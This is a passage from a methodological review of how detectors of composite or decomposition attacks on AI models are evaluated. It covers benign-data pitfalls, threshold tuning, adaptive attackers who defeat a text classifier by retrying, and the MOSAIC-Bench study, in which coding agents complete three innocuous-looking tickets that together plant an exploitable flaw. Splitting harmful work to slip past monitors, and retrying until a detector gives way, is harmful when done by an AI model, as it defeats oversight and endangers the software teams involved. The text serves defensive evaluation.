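Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of the ten faults in every one. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the researchers trained at least partly on information they wouldn't have had in practice. The papers cover malware, network attacks and similar subjects, but tests of composite-attack detectors can go wrong in the same ways.

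The most important problem is probably benign traffic that is too easy to tell apart from attacks. Researchers who study malicious phone apps often take harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mainly from Chinese markets. When Arp and colleagues took both kinds from Google's store, one well-known detector caught 85% of the malicious apps, down from 96%. The detector had partly learned where apps came from, since a link to Google's store had been among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless.

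If a test compares scripted attacks with random chats, a detector may score well just by picking up differences in length, topic or style. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, the benign queries shared an opening that made the attacks almost perfectly detectable until the researchers deleted it. Using benign queries on the same subjects as the attacks makes the test harder, because a detector can't pass by recognising the subject. A tester also needs ordinary traffic, with separate false-positive rates for the matched queries and the ordinary traffic.

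Choosing the threshold that works best on the test data can make a detector look better than it would be in a real service, which has to set the threshold before it sees the attacks. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* set thresholds on separate tasks and didn't change them afterwards. One monitor that judged a cumulative summary refused 0.6% of matched benign queries in the main test, but 64.7% on new task families. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the new tasks would have hidden this failure.

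If one model generates both the training and test attacks, as with the classifier that Brown and colleagues trained, the detector may learn to recognize that model's phrasing. Splitting the data by query can make this worse, because fragments of the same task may end up in both the training and test sets. It is safer to hold out whole tasks for testing and to have a different model or people write the test attacks.

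Labels can also favour a detector. Isak and Dressman counted an attempt as an attack if it met at least 50% of the checklist items, so one that met three of eight counted as benign. Magnet applies a similar rule when it flags users, so these labels may favour it over the other detectors.

A language model applied the checklist, and its errors show why people should check a sample of its marks. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced either of the two items that one task required, but the judge gave it credit in 21.7% of runs because the missing items contained no labels marking them as samples. Two such points out of eight aren't enough for success on their own, but they could turn a partial result into a success. The researchers did at least use different models for judging and detection, so no detector was marked by a copy of itself.

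Attackers in most tests don't respond to the detector. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker who knows how the system works and looks for its weaknesses. In one part of the replay in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, a text classifier held attackers to an average success rate of 8.75% on the first attempt, but one retry raised it to 98.75%. A test that ended at the first block would have made that classifier look excellent. Letting an automated attacker see the detector's decisions takes little extra work, and testers can report the attacker's success rate without publishing the attacks it used.

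### When the harm accumulates in code

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies a related problem in which the defender can inspect everything. An attacker with access to a software team's job list writes three ordinary-looking work tickets. A coding agent completes them one at a time, and the combined changes leave a security flaw in the team's own program. The agent never receives a harmful request. As Isak and Dressman point out, the harm goes into shared code, whereas in a composite attack on a chatbot the answers leave the service and only the attacker holds the complete set. A code reviewer can read all three changes together and doesn't have to guess which accounts belong to one person.

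The benchmark contains 199 sets of three tickets. The researchers kept a set only if the software was still secure after each of the first two tickets and became exploitable after the third. A test program attacks a running copy of the software to check whether the flaw is real, so no language model judges success. The researchers checked 100 of the test's positive results by hand, and all were correct.

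Nine coding agents produced an exploitable program in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice. When the researchers put the whole change into one request, refusals and safer versions kept the rate at or below 20.4% for four of the agents. These rates don't apply to software work in general, since the 199 sets were selected from about 400 candidates.

For the four agents with figures for both split and direct requests, giving them their memory of the earlier tickets closed between 4% and 35% of the gap between the two. The paper says it closed about half. An agent can have the complete history and still not check what the tickets would accomplish together.

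Ten AI reviewers, told to assess the combined changes as a senior engineer would, approved an average of 24.8% of the flawed ones. Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open model, found about 40% of the flaws with this instruction and 88.4% when told to act as a security tester and try to write an attack. Some of this gain may come from selection, because the researchers chose the ticket sets using reviewers with the senior-engineer instruction. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the security-tester instruction.

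With the stricter instruction, Gemma wrongly rejected 28 (4.6%) of 608 real changes from eight public software projects. The rate was zero in two projects and 12% in another, so a team can't assume that the average applies to its own code. The harmless changes also came from different programs than the attacks. Harmless changes to the same functions in the same programs would be a harder test.

If one change in 1,000 were malicious, only about 2% of Gemma's rejections would be correct. A software team might accept that, because each review costs about a tenth of a cent and the false alarms mean a colleague rereads 1 change in 20. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each false alarm closed a customer's account.

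### What a detection claim should report

Anyone who claims that a detector stops composite attacks should report:

- how often the guarded model refuses the tasks directly, and how often the best model an attacker can run himself completes them;
- the attack success rate and uplift with the detector off and on, including retries;
- the share of attackers detected, and how many of them already had enough answers by the first alarm;
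- the false-positive rate per user over a stated period, separately for ordinary users and for people who send matched benign queries, with the number of each;
- the share of flagged users who would be attackers at several assumed prevalences;
- how the test groups queries into users, and what happens when an attacker has several accounts;
- which data set the threshold, and whether any task or generator appears in both training and testing;
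- who or what judged success, and how often human checks agreed;
- what the attacker knew about the detector and whether he could respond to its decisions.
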